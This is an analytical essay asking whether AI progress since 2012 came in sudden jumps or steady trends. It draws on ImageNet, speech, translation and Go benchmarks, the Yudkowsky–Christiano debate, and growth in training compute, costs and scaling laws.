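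METR's time horizon avoids the ceiling, because tasks can always be longer, but its scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human working time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, fitted a curve to the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute that the horizon grew exponentially, but equal percentage gains in it do not represent equal progress in what the systems can do.

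A truly sudden jump stays a jump on any smooth scale, and a sharp corner in a trend stays a corner. But the scale can change how large a jump looks beside earlier gains, and whether a smooth stretch counts as exponential, linear or slowing. Claims about a step are therefore a little safer than claims about exponential growth, at least when there are enough data points to show the step.

### How steps add up to a smooth trend

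Kurzweil expected new techniques to take over from exhausted ones. If they do, the shape of the long-run trend depends on how much each technique improves performance and when it arrives. If a new technique arrives every two years and each adds 10 points, the trend is a straight line rising 5 points a year. If each one instead multiplies performance by four, performance doubles every year on average, and the trend is exponential even though no technique improves for long.

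Bryson made a similar point in her 2018 talk, saying that "a large number of step changes can also become effectively a gradient". She thought this was the best way to think about AI. She added that several gradual changes can also interact to produce what is effectively a step.

Averaging can hide a step even if there is only one technique. Suppose ten fields each gain 20 points in the year they adopt deep learning and nothing afterwards. If one field adopts it each year, the average across all ten rises by 2 points a year for ten years and then stops. Someone looking only at the average during those ten years couldn't tell that it was about to go flat, but separate curves would show each field's score jumping once, on adoption, and then staying flat.

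Ge and colleagues model techniques that multiply one another's effects as a product of logistic curves whose midpoints come one after another. Early on, all the techniques are improving and their growth rates add together. Each time one levels off, it drops out of the sum. With four equally fast techniques, the overall growth rate falls from 4 units to 3, 2, 1 and then 0. Over a few years of noisy data, this could easily pass for exponential growth, but a plot of the logarithm would bend downwards as the techniques dropped out. Ge and colleagues applied a two-technique version to METR's data, with one curve for the underlying language model and another for its training in step-by-step reasoning. The midpoints were November 2024 and June 2026, whereas their single S-curve had its midpoint in June 2025. The estimated date of the slowdown therefore depends partly on how many techniques the forecaster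 assumes.

*S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* notes that researchers who studied innovation in quite different ways kept finding S-curves, though it warns that this research is notoriously poor. Even if S-curves are common, a new technology won't necessarily follow when the old one reaches its limits. Alexander attributes airspeed records to three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. Each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and the record has stood since because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

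### What to look for

Growth in spending could produce any of these shapes, so a fair test has to ask how much of a gain came from better methods and how much from larger computers. With that in mind, these observations would favour each reading:

- Exponential growth: the same percentage gain year after year, continuing well past 2018, on a measure that has no built-in maximum and that someone chose before seeing the results.
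- A single step: one unusually large gain in each field soon after researchers there took up deep learning, with yearly gains then falling back to their earlier size.
- A trend break: yearly gains that stay larger than before long after a field has switched to deep learning, whether or not a jump came first.
- One S-curve: percentage growth that shrinks as the level rises, on new and harder tests as well as on those that programs have nearly solved.
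- Successive S-curves: separate methods that each level off while the overall record keeps climbing, with a new method behind each new climb.

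## Did benchmark results jump once or keep improving?

The yearly ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, is the best single record of the boom. Its main score was top-5 error, the share of test pictures whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. Older methods won the first two contests, AlexNet, a deep network, won in 2012, and deep networks won every contest after that.

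| Year | Winner's error | Runner-up's error | Fall since last year's winner (points) | Ratio to last year's winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 33.6% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 31.0% | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| 2012 | 16.42% | 26.17% | 9.4 | 0.64 |
| 2013 | 11.74% | 12.95% | 4.7 | 0.71 |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 7.32% | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.58% | 3.1 | 0.54 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 3.03% | 0.6 | 0.84 |
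| 2017 | 2.25% | 2.48% | 0.7 | 0.75 |

The errors up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), those for 2015 and 2016 from ImageNet's official results, and the last pair from *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017). All the entries in the table used only the competition's own training pictures. AlexNet's makers also entered a version trained on extra pictures, which had an error of 15.3%.

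The ImageNet error rate fell by almost twice as many percentage points in 2012 as in any other year, but the two largest proportional falls came after AlexNet. The error rate fell by 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013, 43% in 2014 and 46% in 2015. Progress then slowed, with falls of 16% in 2016 and 25% in 2017.

The winning error fell by an average of 39% a year from 2011 to 2015 and by 21% a year over the next two years, which fits Chollet's remark about diminishing returns in vision in 2016 and 2017 fairly well. But 21% is still more than twice the 9% fall in 2011, the last contest before deep learning. So progress had not returned to its earlier rate by 2017, which counts against a one-off step. This comparison is shaky because 9% is a single year's change. The organisers also changed some categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests, so part of the change in those years could reflect easier or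 harder categories. The dataset stayed the same from 2012.

Individual teams' results show both a single jump and continued improvement. The University of Amsterdam's error rate fell from 29.6% in 2012 to 14.3% in 2013, when most of the field switched to deep networks, and then only to 12.1% in 2014, which looks like a single step. Oxford's fell from 27.0% to 15.2% in 2013, and then more than halved to 7.3% after the team tried networks with up to 19 layers. The single-step view would be much stronger if every team's results had followed Amsterdam's pattern.

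Yearly results also lump smaller advances together. Between the 2014 and 2015 contests, *Batch Normalization* (2015) reported an error of 4.82%, just ahead of another group's 4.94%. The 2015 winner, described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), had up to 152 layers and reached 3.57%. The single large fall in the table therefore combines at least three smaller ones within about a year.

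### How large was AlexNet's jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early the new record came, given the previous record and the rate of progress up to then. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is 100 or more. It also judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a definite departure from it.

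AI Impacts found that 20 of its 38 hand-picked trends had at least one sudden jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports a smaller jump for AlexNet, of 3, 4 or 6 years depending on the scale.

The winning error fell by 2.4 points in 2011 and by 9.4 points in 2012. At the 2011 rate, the second fall would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about 3 years early. On a logarithmic scale, where equal proportional falls count equally, the 2012 fall was 5.1 times the 2011 fall, so AlexNet was about 4 years early. AI Impacts also used one divided by the error rate. The 2012 change on that measure was 6.7 times the 2011 change, so AI Impacts estimated that AlexNet was about 6 years early.

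All three answers are weak because they rest on one earlier change, between two contests. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the curve before AlexNet is "entirely ambiguous". A slightly different starting point can put the result above the ten-year threshold. The best of the other entries in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, a little worse than the winner of 2011. If that entry marks how far older methods had come, they had improved by only 2 points in two years, and AlexNet was 9.8 points ahead of them. At that rate, its lead was about 10 years in points and 12 on the logarithmic scale. This calculation uses the same competition as AI Impacts' own and gives the opposite result, though it isn't clearly better, because the 2012 categories may have been harder.

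The ten-year threshold is also demanding for a young, fast-moving field. The 2012 image recognition contest showed three to six years of extra progress at once, which is a big jump by most standards. So AI Impacts' finding should not count as evidence that progress was smooth. It rules out, at most, a jump on the scale of the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which AI Impacts puts at about 2,000 years of progress.

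### Did ImageNet scores run into a ceiling?

Wrong labels in the test set keep the lowest practical error rate somewhat above zero. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures and found that about 5, or 0.3%, had the wrong label. With so few found, the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.8%. Even so, the 2017 winner made several times as many errors as wrong labels could explain.

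Ambiguous pictures are a bigger problem, because many photographs contain several of the listed objects but the competition accepted only one label as correct. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 24 errors (1.6% of the sample) by GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, to such pictures. A program can correctly name objects in a picture and still be marked wrong. However, its five guesses will often include the accepted label, and a human who labelled the same pictures made only 12 errors of this kind.

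The higher the limit, the more it matters. If 0.3% of pictures were impossible to get right, the avoidable error fell by 18% in 2016 and 27% in 2017, close to the raw figures. If 1.5% were impossible, the avoidable error fell by 28% in 2016, which was still a weak year, and by 50% in 2017, which was as good a year as 2014.

Results on a harder task from the same competition suggest that the ceiling doesn't fully explain the 2016 slowdown. From 2013, programs also had to find and draw a box around every object in a picture that belonged to one of 200 categories. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100. The winners scored 22.6 in 2013, 43.9 in 2014, 62.1 in 2015, 66.3 in 2016 and 73.2 in 2017. From each year to the next, the distance to a perfect score shrank by 28%, 32%, 11% and 21%. Progress on this task therefore also slowed in 2016, when programs were still far from perfect.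 A lack of competition doesn't seem to explain the slowdown either, since eight teams in that year's official ImageNet results had classification errors between 2.99% and 3.36%.

The detection score nearly doubled in 2014, partly because the organisers supplied more training pictures that year. Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that each kind of extra data accounted for about 1 to 4 points of the 21-point gain. Most of the rest came from changes in method. The 2013 winner had still relied mainly on older techniques and used a deep network only to adjust its scores, whereas almost every team in 2014 built on deep networks. Object detection therefore had its own jump in the same competition, about two years after AlexNet.

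Nothing about human-level performance would make a network stop improving, though people often treat it as another ceiling. The winning error fell to less than half the human level. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a trained person's error as about 5% and credits He and colleagues' network with being the first to beat it, though *Batch Normalization* had reported a lower error months earlier. The human figure isn't very reliable, because it comes from one person, who practised on 500 pictures and then had an error of 5.1% on 1,500 others. A second person, who practised on only 100, had an error of 12.0%. Many of the first person's mistakes were about fine distinctions, such as which of more than 120 breeds of dog was in a picture, and about a quarter came from not knowing that the right category was on the list.

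The official ImageNet competition ended in 2017. ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017), the announcement for that year's workshop, calls that year's competition the last, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes the benchmark's job as "essentially done" by then. The contest results therefore cannot show whether progress in image recognition had permanently slowed.

### Did the gains carry over to new pictures?

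Researchers used the same test pictures for years and kept the designs that scored best on them, so the steady gains could have come from networks becoming good at those particular pictures and little else. If so, the boom after 2012 would be partly an illusion.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by making a new test set of 10,000 pictures. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers select the valid ones using the original instructions. They then tested dozens of existing programs, from a pre-2012 method called Fisher vectors to the best networks of 2018, on both sets. The table shows top-1 accuracy, which counts only a program's first guess.

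| Program | Original pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 (Oxford's design of 2014) | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 (He and colleagues' design of 2015) | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet (the best on the original pictures) | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every program scored lower on the new pictures, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. When allowed five guesses per picture, the best network dropped from 96% to 90%. The winners of 2013 and 2014 had scored 89% and 93% on the original test, so Recht and colleagues describe the loss as about five years of progress.

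The networks scored lower on the new pictures than on the original ones, but their ranking hardly changed. Later networks lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. If researchers had been tuning their networks to the original pictures, the later ones should have lost more, because they came after more rounds of tuning. Each extra point of accuracy on the original pictures went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. Between AlexNet and PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original pictures and 28.2 on the new ones.

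Recht and colleagues think their pictures were slightly harder than the originals. When they kept only the easiest pictures they had collected, the programs scored almost as well as they had on the original test. A difference in difficulty would explain why every program scored lower, and it also means that a program's exact score is less informative than it seems. A network that beats a person on one set of photographs could fall well short on another set that looks much the same.

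The progress after 2012 was real, although its size depends on how it is measured. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by more percentage points on the new pictures than on the old ones, but top-1 error fell by a smaller proportion, 50% compared with 61%. A single step in 2012 cannot account for errors halving over about six years.

### Speech, translation and Go

If the boom was a one-off step, other fields should each show a jump followed by slower progress. The table compares the last good results of older methods with early and later results from deep networks.

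| Field and measure | Older methods | First strong deep networks | Later deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: word error rate on Switchboard (lower is better) | 23.6%, or 17.1% with more training data | 16.1% (2011) | 8.0% (2015), 5.1% (2017) |
| Translation: BLEU, English to French (higher is better) | 37.0 (2014) | 34.8 (2014) | 41.2 (2016), 41.8 (2017) |
| Go: Elo rating (higher is better) | about 1,930 (2015) | about 3,140 (2015) | about 5,190 (2017) |

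In 2011 a team at Microsoft reported that a deep network had a word error rate of 16.1% on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The word error rate counts the words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words people spoke. An older system trained on the same 309 hours of speech had a rate of 23.6%, so the deep network cut errors by about a third, similar to AlexNet's improvement. But a more elaborate older system trained on 2,000 hours of speech had reached 17.1%, so the best available score improved by only one percentage point.

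Progress in speech did not slow afterwards. IBM reported an error rate of 8.0% in 2015, and Microsoft reported 5.9% in 2016 and 5.1% in 2017. The error rate fell by about 16% a year from 2011 to 2015 and by about 20% a year over the next two years. In proportional terms, then, the Switchboard results give little support to Chollet's claim of diminishing returns. The gains did shrink in percentage points, but by 2017 the error rate was only about five points above zero. Microsoft and IBM put the error rate of professional human transcribers at 5.9% and 5.1% respectively, so some of the remaining mistakes probably came from recordings that people also found hard.

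Translation scores did not jump when deep learning arrived. The usual measure, BLEU, scores a program's translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a human one. On a standard English-to-French test from 2014, the best older system scored 37.0 and a Google network of the same year scored 34.8. Google's much larger system of 2016 scored 41.2, and the Transformer scored 41.8 a year later. The Transformer made more difference from English to German, scoring 28.4 against about 26.3 for the best earlier networks and 20.7 for the best older system of 2014.

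People who used Google Translate saw a much more sudden improvement. The research had been improving for two years, but Google kept its older system running until late 2016 and then switched several major languages to the new one. In Google's own tests, human raters judged that the new system made about 60% fewer errors on average.

Go is the clearest case of a jump. DeepMind reported in January 2016 that AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It put AlphaGo's Elo rating at about 3,140 and the best competing program's at about 1,930. A gap of 1,200 points means odds of roughly a thousand to one in favor of the stronger player. This AlphaGo ran on many machines, but a single-machine version was still rated about 2,890, so the extra machines explain only a small part of the gap. On the Elo scale, progress in Go seems unlikely to have been as linear and predictable as Bryson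 described.

Go ratings didn't level off after their jump, either. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero was rated about 2,000 points higher. In chess, by contrast, AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in the ratings of the best programs between 1984 and 2018. Over that period, computers went from losing to the world champion to beating him.

The jumps came at different times in different fields and varied a lot in size. In Go, a single system made an enormous jump. AlexNet brought a large jump in image recognition. On Switchboard, the gain was large between comparable methods but modest in the best score. In translation, deep networks started behind the older methods and overtook them over a couple of years. Progress had not ended in any of these fields by 2017, which counts against a pure step. The boom could still have been one long transition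 that was unfinished by then, since laboratories were making their networks larger throughout.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on jumps and trends

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both research the risks of advanced AI, argued about whether progress comes in jumps or follows trends. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy gradually enough that world output would double over four years before it ever doubled in one, while Yudkowsky expected much less warning. They were mainly concerned with the future, but both drew on the history of the boom, and AlphaGo came up repeatedly. Scott Alexander summarised the exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

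Christiano's general argument is that before anyone builds a very good version of something, someone can usually build a slightly worse one. The worse one is useful too, so people build it, and progress looks gradual. Yudkowsky replied with the example of AlphaGo, which added little to existing AI technology yet broke the trend in Go. A program can have nearly all of the necessary ideas and still perform far worse than one that has all of them.

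Christiano's best answer was that few people had been trying to build better Go programs. Go programs earned little money, so nobody had paid for the intermediate steps between the older programs and AlphaGo. If companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, they would look for every improvement, leaving fewer large improvements for one team to make at once.

ImageNet gives some support to this. In 2012, when there were 29 entries, AlexNet's error was 37% lower than the runner-up's. The next year there were 81 entries, and from then until 2017 the winner's lead was never more than about 9%. In 2015 it was 0.4%, or 14 pictures in a test set of 100,000. The yearly gains stayed large for several years, but they came from many teams rather than one. Speech and translation also fit, because companies had been paying for better systems long before deep learning, and in both fields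 deep learning's first results were close to the existing record. However, this is a weak test because it covers only four fields, which were picked after the fact.

The crowd also came to ImageNet only after AlexNet had won, and because it had won. Investment may smooth out progress on an approach that everyone already believes in, while new approaches still come as a surprise from small groups. Brooks's remark about sudden improvements from the backwaters of AI research describes the same possibility. Christiano could answer that there will be fewer backwaters once enough money is involved. That is plausible, but it is hard to check using a period when most of AI was a backwater.

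Yudkowsky's other reply is harder to answer. He accepted that someone can usually find a smooth curve after the event, but objected that nobody knows in advance how that curve relates to the abilities people care about. In the discussion of Alexander's summary, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT language models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard text-prediction test. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that nobody could have used that trend to predict the score at which a model would become useful. He added that trends continue only because somebody finds the next S-curve. He also said that Go programs relying on the older search method had stagnated before AlphaGo and still could not match human champions in 2021.

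Christiano thought that if benchmarks were the wrong measure, Yudkowsky should propose another, such as the money AI earns or the jobs it does, and Christiano would forecast gradual change in that too. This is a fair demand, because without a named measure, a claim that progress will jump is as hard to test as Musk's claim that it was exponential. But they struggled to find any near-term question on which they disagreed. Both expected the trends to continue for some time, and they differed mainly on what would happen at the end.

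Christiano and Yudkowsky are each right about part of the record from 2012 to 2017. Christiano's view fits most of the ImageNet gains after 2012, the progress in speech recognition, and the slow overtaking of older methods in translation. Yudkowsky's fits AlphaGo and, to a lesser degree, AlexNet. Google Translate fits both, because a researcher tracking BLEU scores would have seen gradual improvement, while a user waiting for a better translation would have seen a sudden jump.

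## How much of the progress came from growing computing power?

The networks behind these records kept getting bigger, and bigger networks take more arithmetic to train. *AI and Compute*, a May 2018 article by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, estimated that training compute rose about 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Much of the boom could therefore have come from increased spending, and such gains continue only while somebody keeps paying for more compute.

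### Counting the operations

*AI and Compute* measures training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute in two ways, and both can be applied to AlexNet.

The first way starts from the hardware. AlexNet's makers reported that training took five to six days on two graphics processors, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips rarely run at top speed for long, so OpenAI assumed a third of it:

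2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The second way counts the arithmetic itself. AlexNet went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times, and each picture took about 0.75 billion pairs of one multiplication and one addition. Backpropagation's backward pass roughly triples the work:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

That comes to 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI gives 0.0054, presumably from less rounded inputs. For other systems, it aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a factor of 300,000.

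The headline figures are also consistent. A 300,000-fold rise in training compute is about 18 doublings, which would take 62 months at OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, close to the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had doubled every two years, it would have grown only about sixfold over the same period.

In 2019 OpenAI published an addendum that extended the record back to the perceptron, an early neural network, and found that the computing power researchers used had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. The older estimates could be off by a factor of ten or so, but over half a century that hardly affects the estimated growth rate. OpenAI also found that the field's booms and funding collapses had little effect on how much computing power researchers used.

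*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found the same bend in a much larger set of 123 systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. There was no noticeable jump at the changeover, and dating it to 2010 or 2012 made almost no difference. The trend therefore broke without a step, and the break is much clearer than any in the benchmark results. But compute is an input to research, so its growth shows how much more effort laboratories were making and is little evidence by itself of how much progress they made.

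### Who could afford the trend?

Faster chips explain only part of the growth in computing power. According to OpenAI, most large-scale results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, each capable of 1 to 2 trillion operations a second. Over the next two years, they used 10 to 100, each capable of 5 to 10 trillion. At the top of those ranges, the number of chips rose about twelvefold and the speed of each chip fivefold. Splitting a training run over more chips then began to bring diminishing returns, until researchers found methods that could use many more at once. AlphaGo Zero, for example, could run thousands of its practice games at the same time.

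Amodei and Hernandez accepted that the cost of adding chips would eventually end the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. They thought the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further and told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on existing types of hardware.

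Two months after *AI and Compute*, Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long companies and governments could afford this growth in compute. He put the cost of the whole AlphaGo Zero project at roughly $10 million. Compute was growing about tenfold every year, while the price of an operation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so nearly all of the growth had to come from higher spending. Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google. For the US government, he set the limit at $200 billion, or 1% of national output, roughly the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

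On these assumptions, companies would run out of money in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Carey made a small error in combining the two growth rates, and the correct figures are a few months shorter. Because spending grows exponentially, even a thousandfold fall in the price of computing, beyond the normal improvement, would add only three or four years.

Carey meant these as upper limits, and he still thought the trend mattered. Another 3.5 years of it would bring the largest experiment to about 7 million petaflop/s-days, the middle estimate of the computing needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. Very roughly, that would also be enough to train a program to an adult's level if its learning method were as efficient as the brain's, which Carey acknowledged is a very big "if".

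In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel drew a gloomier conclusion from the same data. People had already seen how much AI had improved, so if compute had grown faster than they realised, each unit of it must have produced less progress than they thought.

Suppose a score rose by 36 points in five years. If compute doubled every two years, that would be 2.5 doublings, with a gain of about 14 points per doubling. If compute doubled 18 times instead, the gain was only 2 points per doubling. The score's rise would then slow from about 7 points a year to 1 once compute went back to doubling every two years. On this reading, the boom depended on a temporary rise in spending, and people would be disappointed by how far AI had got when the spending levelled off.

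Garfinkel considered this the default interpretation. When research budgets in other fields, such as drug development, grow quickly without faster results, people usually take it as bad news, and he wanted to hear why AI should be different. It might be different if AI became far more useful on reaching some level of compute, as Carey's comparison with the brain suggests. Fast growth would then bring that moment closer, even with poor returns along the way. Garfinkel accepted that this was possible but doubted that anyone could make every step of the argument convincing.

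### What happened to the trend after 2018

At first, the trend seemed to stop almost immediately. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) found less than one doubling in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. The largest run of 2020 was for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Sevilla and colleagues report Lyzhov's finding that it used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that staying on the trend line would have required an experiment about 100 times larger than GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run would have been several hundred times larger than GPT-3 by the month GPT-3 came out.

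The stall came well before Carey's limits. GPT-3 may have cost between $5 million and $12 million, and Google or Amazon could have paid many times that, so a lack of money can't explain the stall.

The better explanation is that AlphaGo Zero was an unusual point to measure from. It trained on games against itself, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, noted in a 2024 analysis that these games took most of its compute. AlexNet trained on pictures that people had taken and labelled online, and their work wasn't counted as compute. Epoch found that AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master were enough on their own to distort the trend, making growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterward.

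Epoch AI's table of models gives a newer figure for AlphaGo Zero of 6.5 × 10^20 operations, about 250 times fewer than the estimate behind the 300,000-fold rise. The lower figure appears to cover only the adjustments to the network's weights, not the practice games. By that count, the largest training run up to May 2018 is that of an image network called ResNeXt-101 32x48d. The table below compares the two routes from AlexNet to GPT-3.

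| From | To | Growth in compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | AlphaGo Zero, with practice games (2017) | about 300,000-fold | 3.4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, with practice games | GPT-3 (2020) | 1.5-fold | more than 2 years |
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNeXt (2018) | about 18,500-fold | 4.7 months |
| ResNeXt (2018) | GPT-3 (2020) | about 36-fold | 4.8 months |

In the first two rows, explosive growth stops suddenly, while in the last two almost nothing changes. Leaving out the practice games isn't obviously right, because DeepMind did use that computing power. But a trend that depends this heavily on one Go program is a poor guide to the field. By Sevilla and colleagues' count, the original analysis had only 15 systems, and an unusually high point at the end of such a short series makes the line too steep.

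Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. To deal with the AlphaGo problem, they treated very large models from late 2015 onwards as a separate group, whose training compute started far above the rest and doubled about every 10 months. They weren't confident in this division, and in 2024 Epoch dropped it and instead followed the ten largest models at any time.

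Growth probably slowed somewhat around 2018, even when the two Go programs are excluded. Epoch found that the compute of the ten largest models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, but only 4.2-fold a year after 2018. One possible reason is that the experiments of the early boom were tiny compared with what existing computers could handle, so researchers could grow them quickly at first but later had to wait for new machines. Epoch offers this explanation tentatively, and the date and size of the slowdown both depend on the method of fitting.

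The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. It found that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a range of four- to sixfold a year. The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or nearly 6 million petaflop/s-days. That brought Grok 4 close to Carey's brain milestone in 2025, whereas his trend would have reached it around the start of 2022.

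Compute has grown exponentially for more than a decade, but more slowly than OpenAI estimated. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months would multiply compute by about 11 each year, while a doubling time of 5.2 months multiplies it by about 5. Over five years, compute would grow around 200,000-fold at the first rate and around 3,000-fold at the second.

### The bill so far

Slower growth in computing power delayed the cost problem but did not solve it. Epoch AI divides the growth since 2018 into three parts. Each year, the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of the run by 1.53, and the speed of each chip, the only part that comes from better hardware, by 1.41.

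Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in computing power. A laboratory that trains one model for years ends up using outdated methods and chips, and Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, training runs for the largest models will reach that length around 2027. Laboratories would then need to add chips faster to keep computing power growing at the same pace.

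*Trends in AI* reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarterly spending is equivalent to close to $40 billion a year, twice what Carey thought a large technology company could put into one experiment.

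The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's covers all its computing, including answering customers. Even within research, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most of the computing money goes to work other than final training runs. But Carey's limit was based on 2018 research budgets, and companies can raise far more than that when investors and customers expect a return. OpenAI had already said in 2018 that the future of the trend depended on "sufficient economic incentive".

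Growth in compute still has some limit. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and at that pace it would pass $200 billion, Carey's figure for the US government, in a little over a year. Earlier warnings of a limit came too soon. In January 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser judged that cost, chip supply and engineering problems made the growth unsustainable, and thought a slowdown might already have begun. But they had extrapolated from the 3.4-month doubling time, which was faster than the real trend.

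### What ten times the compute buys

By the early 2020s researchers could say fairly exactly what a larger training run would achieve, at least on one measure. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, write that the general performance of language models improves predictably with compute, and cite work that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. The formula that describes such a relationship is a scaling law, and it usually takes the form of a power law:

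L = a · C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, a is a constant, and L is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. A language model's loss is high when it gives a low probability to the word that comes next. The exponent b sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows.

Researchers have reported exponents of around 0.05 for language models, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The table starts from a loss of 100 and a $1 million training run, with the price of computing held fixed.

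| Compute | Cost of the run | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 100 | – |
| 10 | $10 million | 89.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | $100 million | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | 70.8 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | $10 billion | 63.1 | 7.7 |

Over time, this looks like steady progress. If compute grows exponentially, as C = C₀·e^(gt), the loss is L₀·e^(−bgt), which falls by the same percentage every year. The loss falls by 11% a year when compute grows tenfold a year, and by about 8% when it grows fivefold.

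It is equally right to call this diminishing returns, because each 11% cut in the loss costs more than the last. The first costs an extra $9 million and the fourth an extra $9 billion. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, so the 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would have reduced a loss of this kind by only 47%.

This kind of progress also depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute went back to doubling every two years, the loss would fall by less than 2% a year. Many scaling laws also include a minimum loss that no amount of compute can get below, since even a perfect model couldn't always predict the next word. Near that minimum, the gains shrink faster than in the table.

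A small cut in loss may still matter a great deal. A loss of 79 instead of 89 means nothing to a person who wants a letter translated, and the formula can't predict which abilities appear between the two. Yudkowsky and Gwern Branwen pointed to this gap between loss and abilities in the argument about jumps and trends.

### How much of the boom did compute explain?

The 300,000-fold rise describes the system that used the most computing power at each time, but the systems that set benchmark records often used much less. The next table lists Epoch's compute estimates alongside ImageNet competition error rates.

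| Network | Year | Training compute (AlexNet = 1) | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 16.4% |
| Oxford's VGG-19 | 2014 | 23 | 7.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 3 | 6.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 21 | 3.6% |

The compute figures are for single networks. The competition entries combined several, but in roughly similar numbers, so the comparison between them should hold.

Between 2012 and 2015 the winner's error fell by 78% while compute rose about 21-fold. With an exponent of 0.05, that much extra compute would have cut the error by only 14%. But image recognition may have a different exponent from language, and classification error is not the same as loss, so we can't simply attribute the gap between 14% and 78% to better designs. The two networks from 2014 are more direct evidence that design mattered, since VGG-19 used about seven times as much compute as GoogLeNet and did slightly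 worse.

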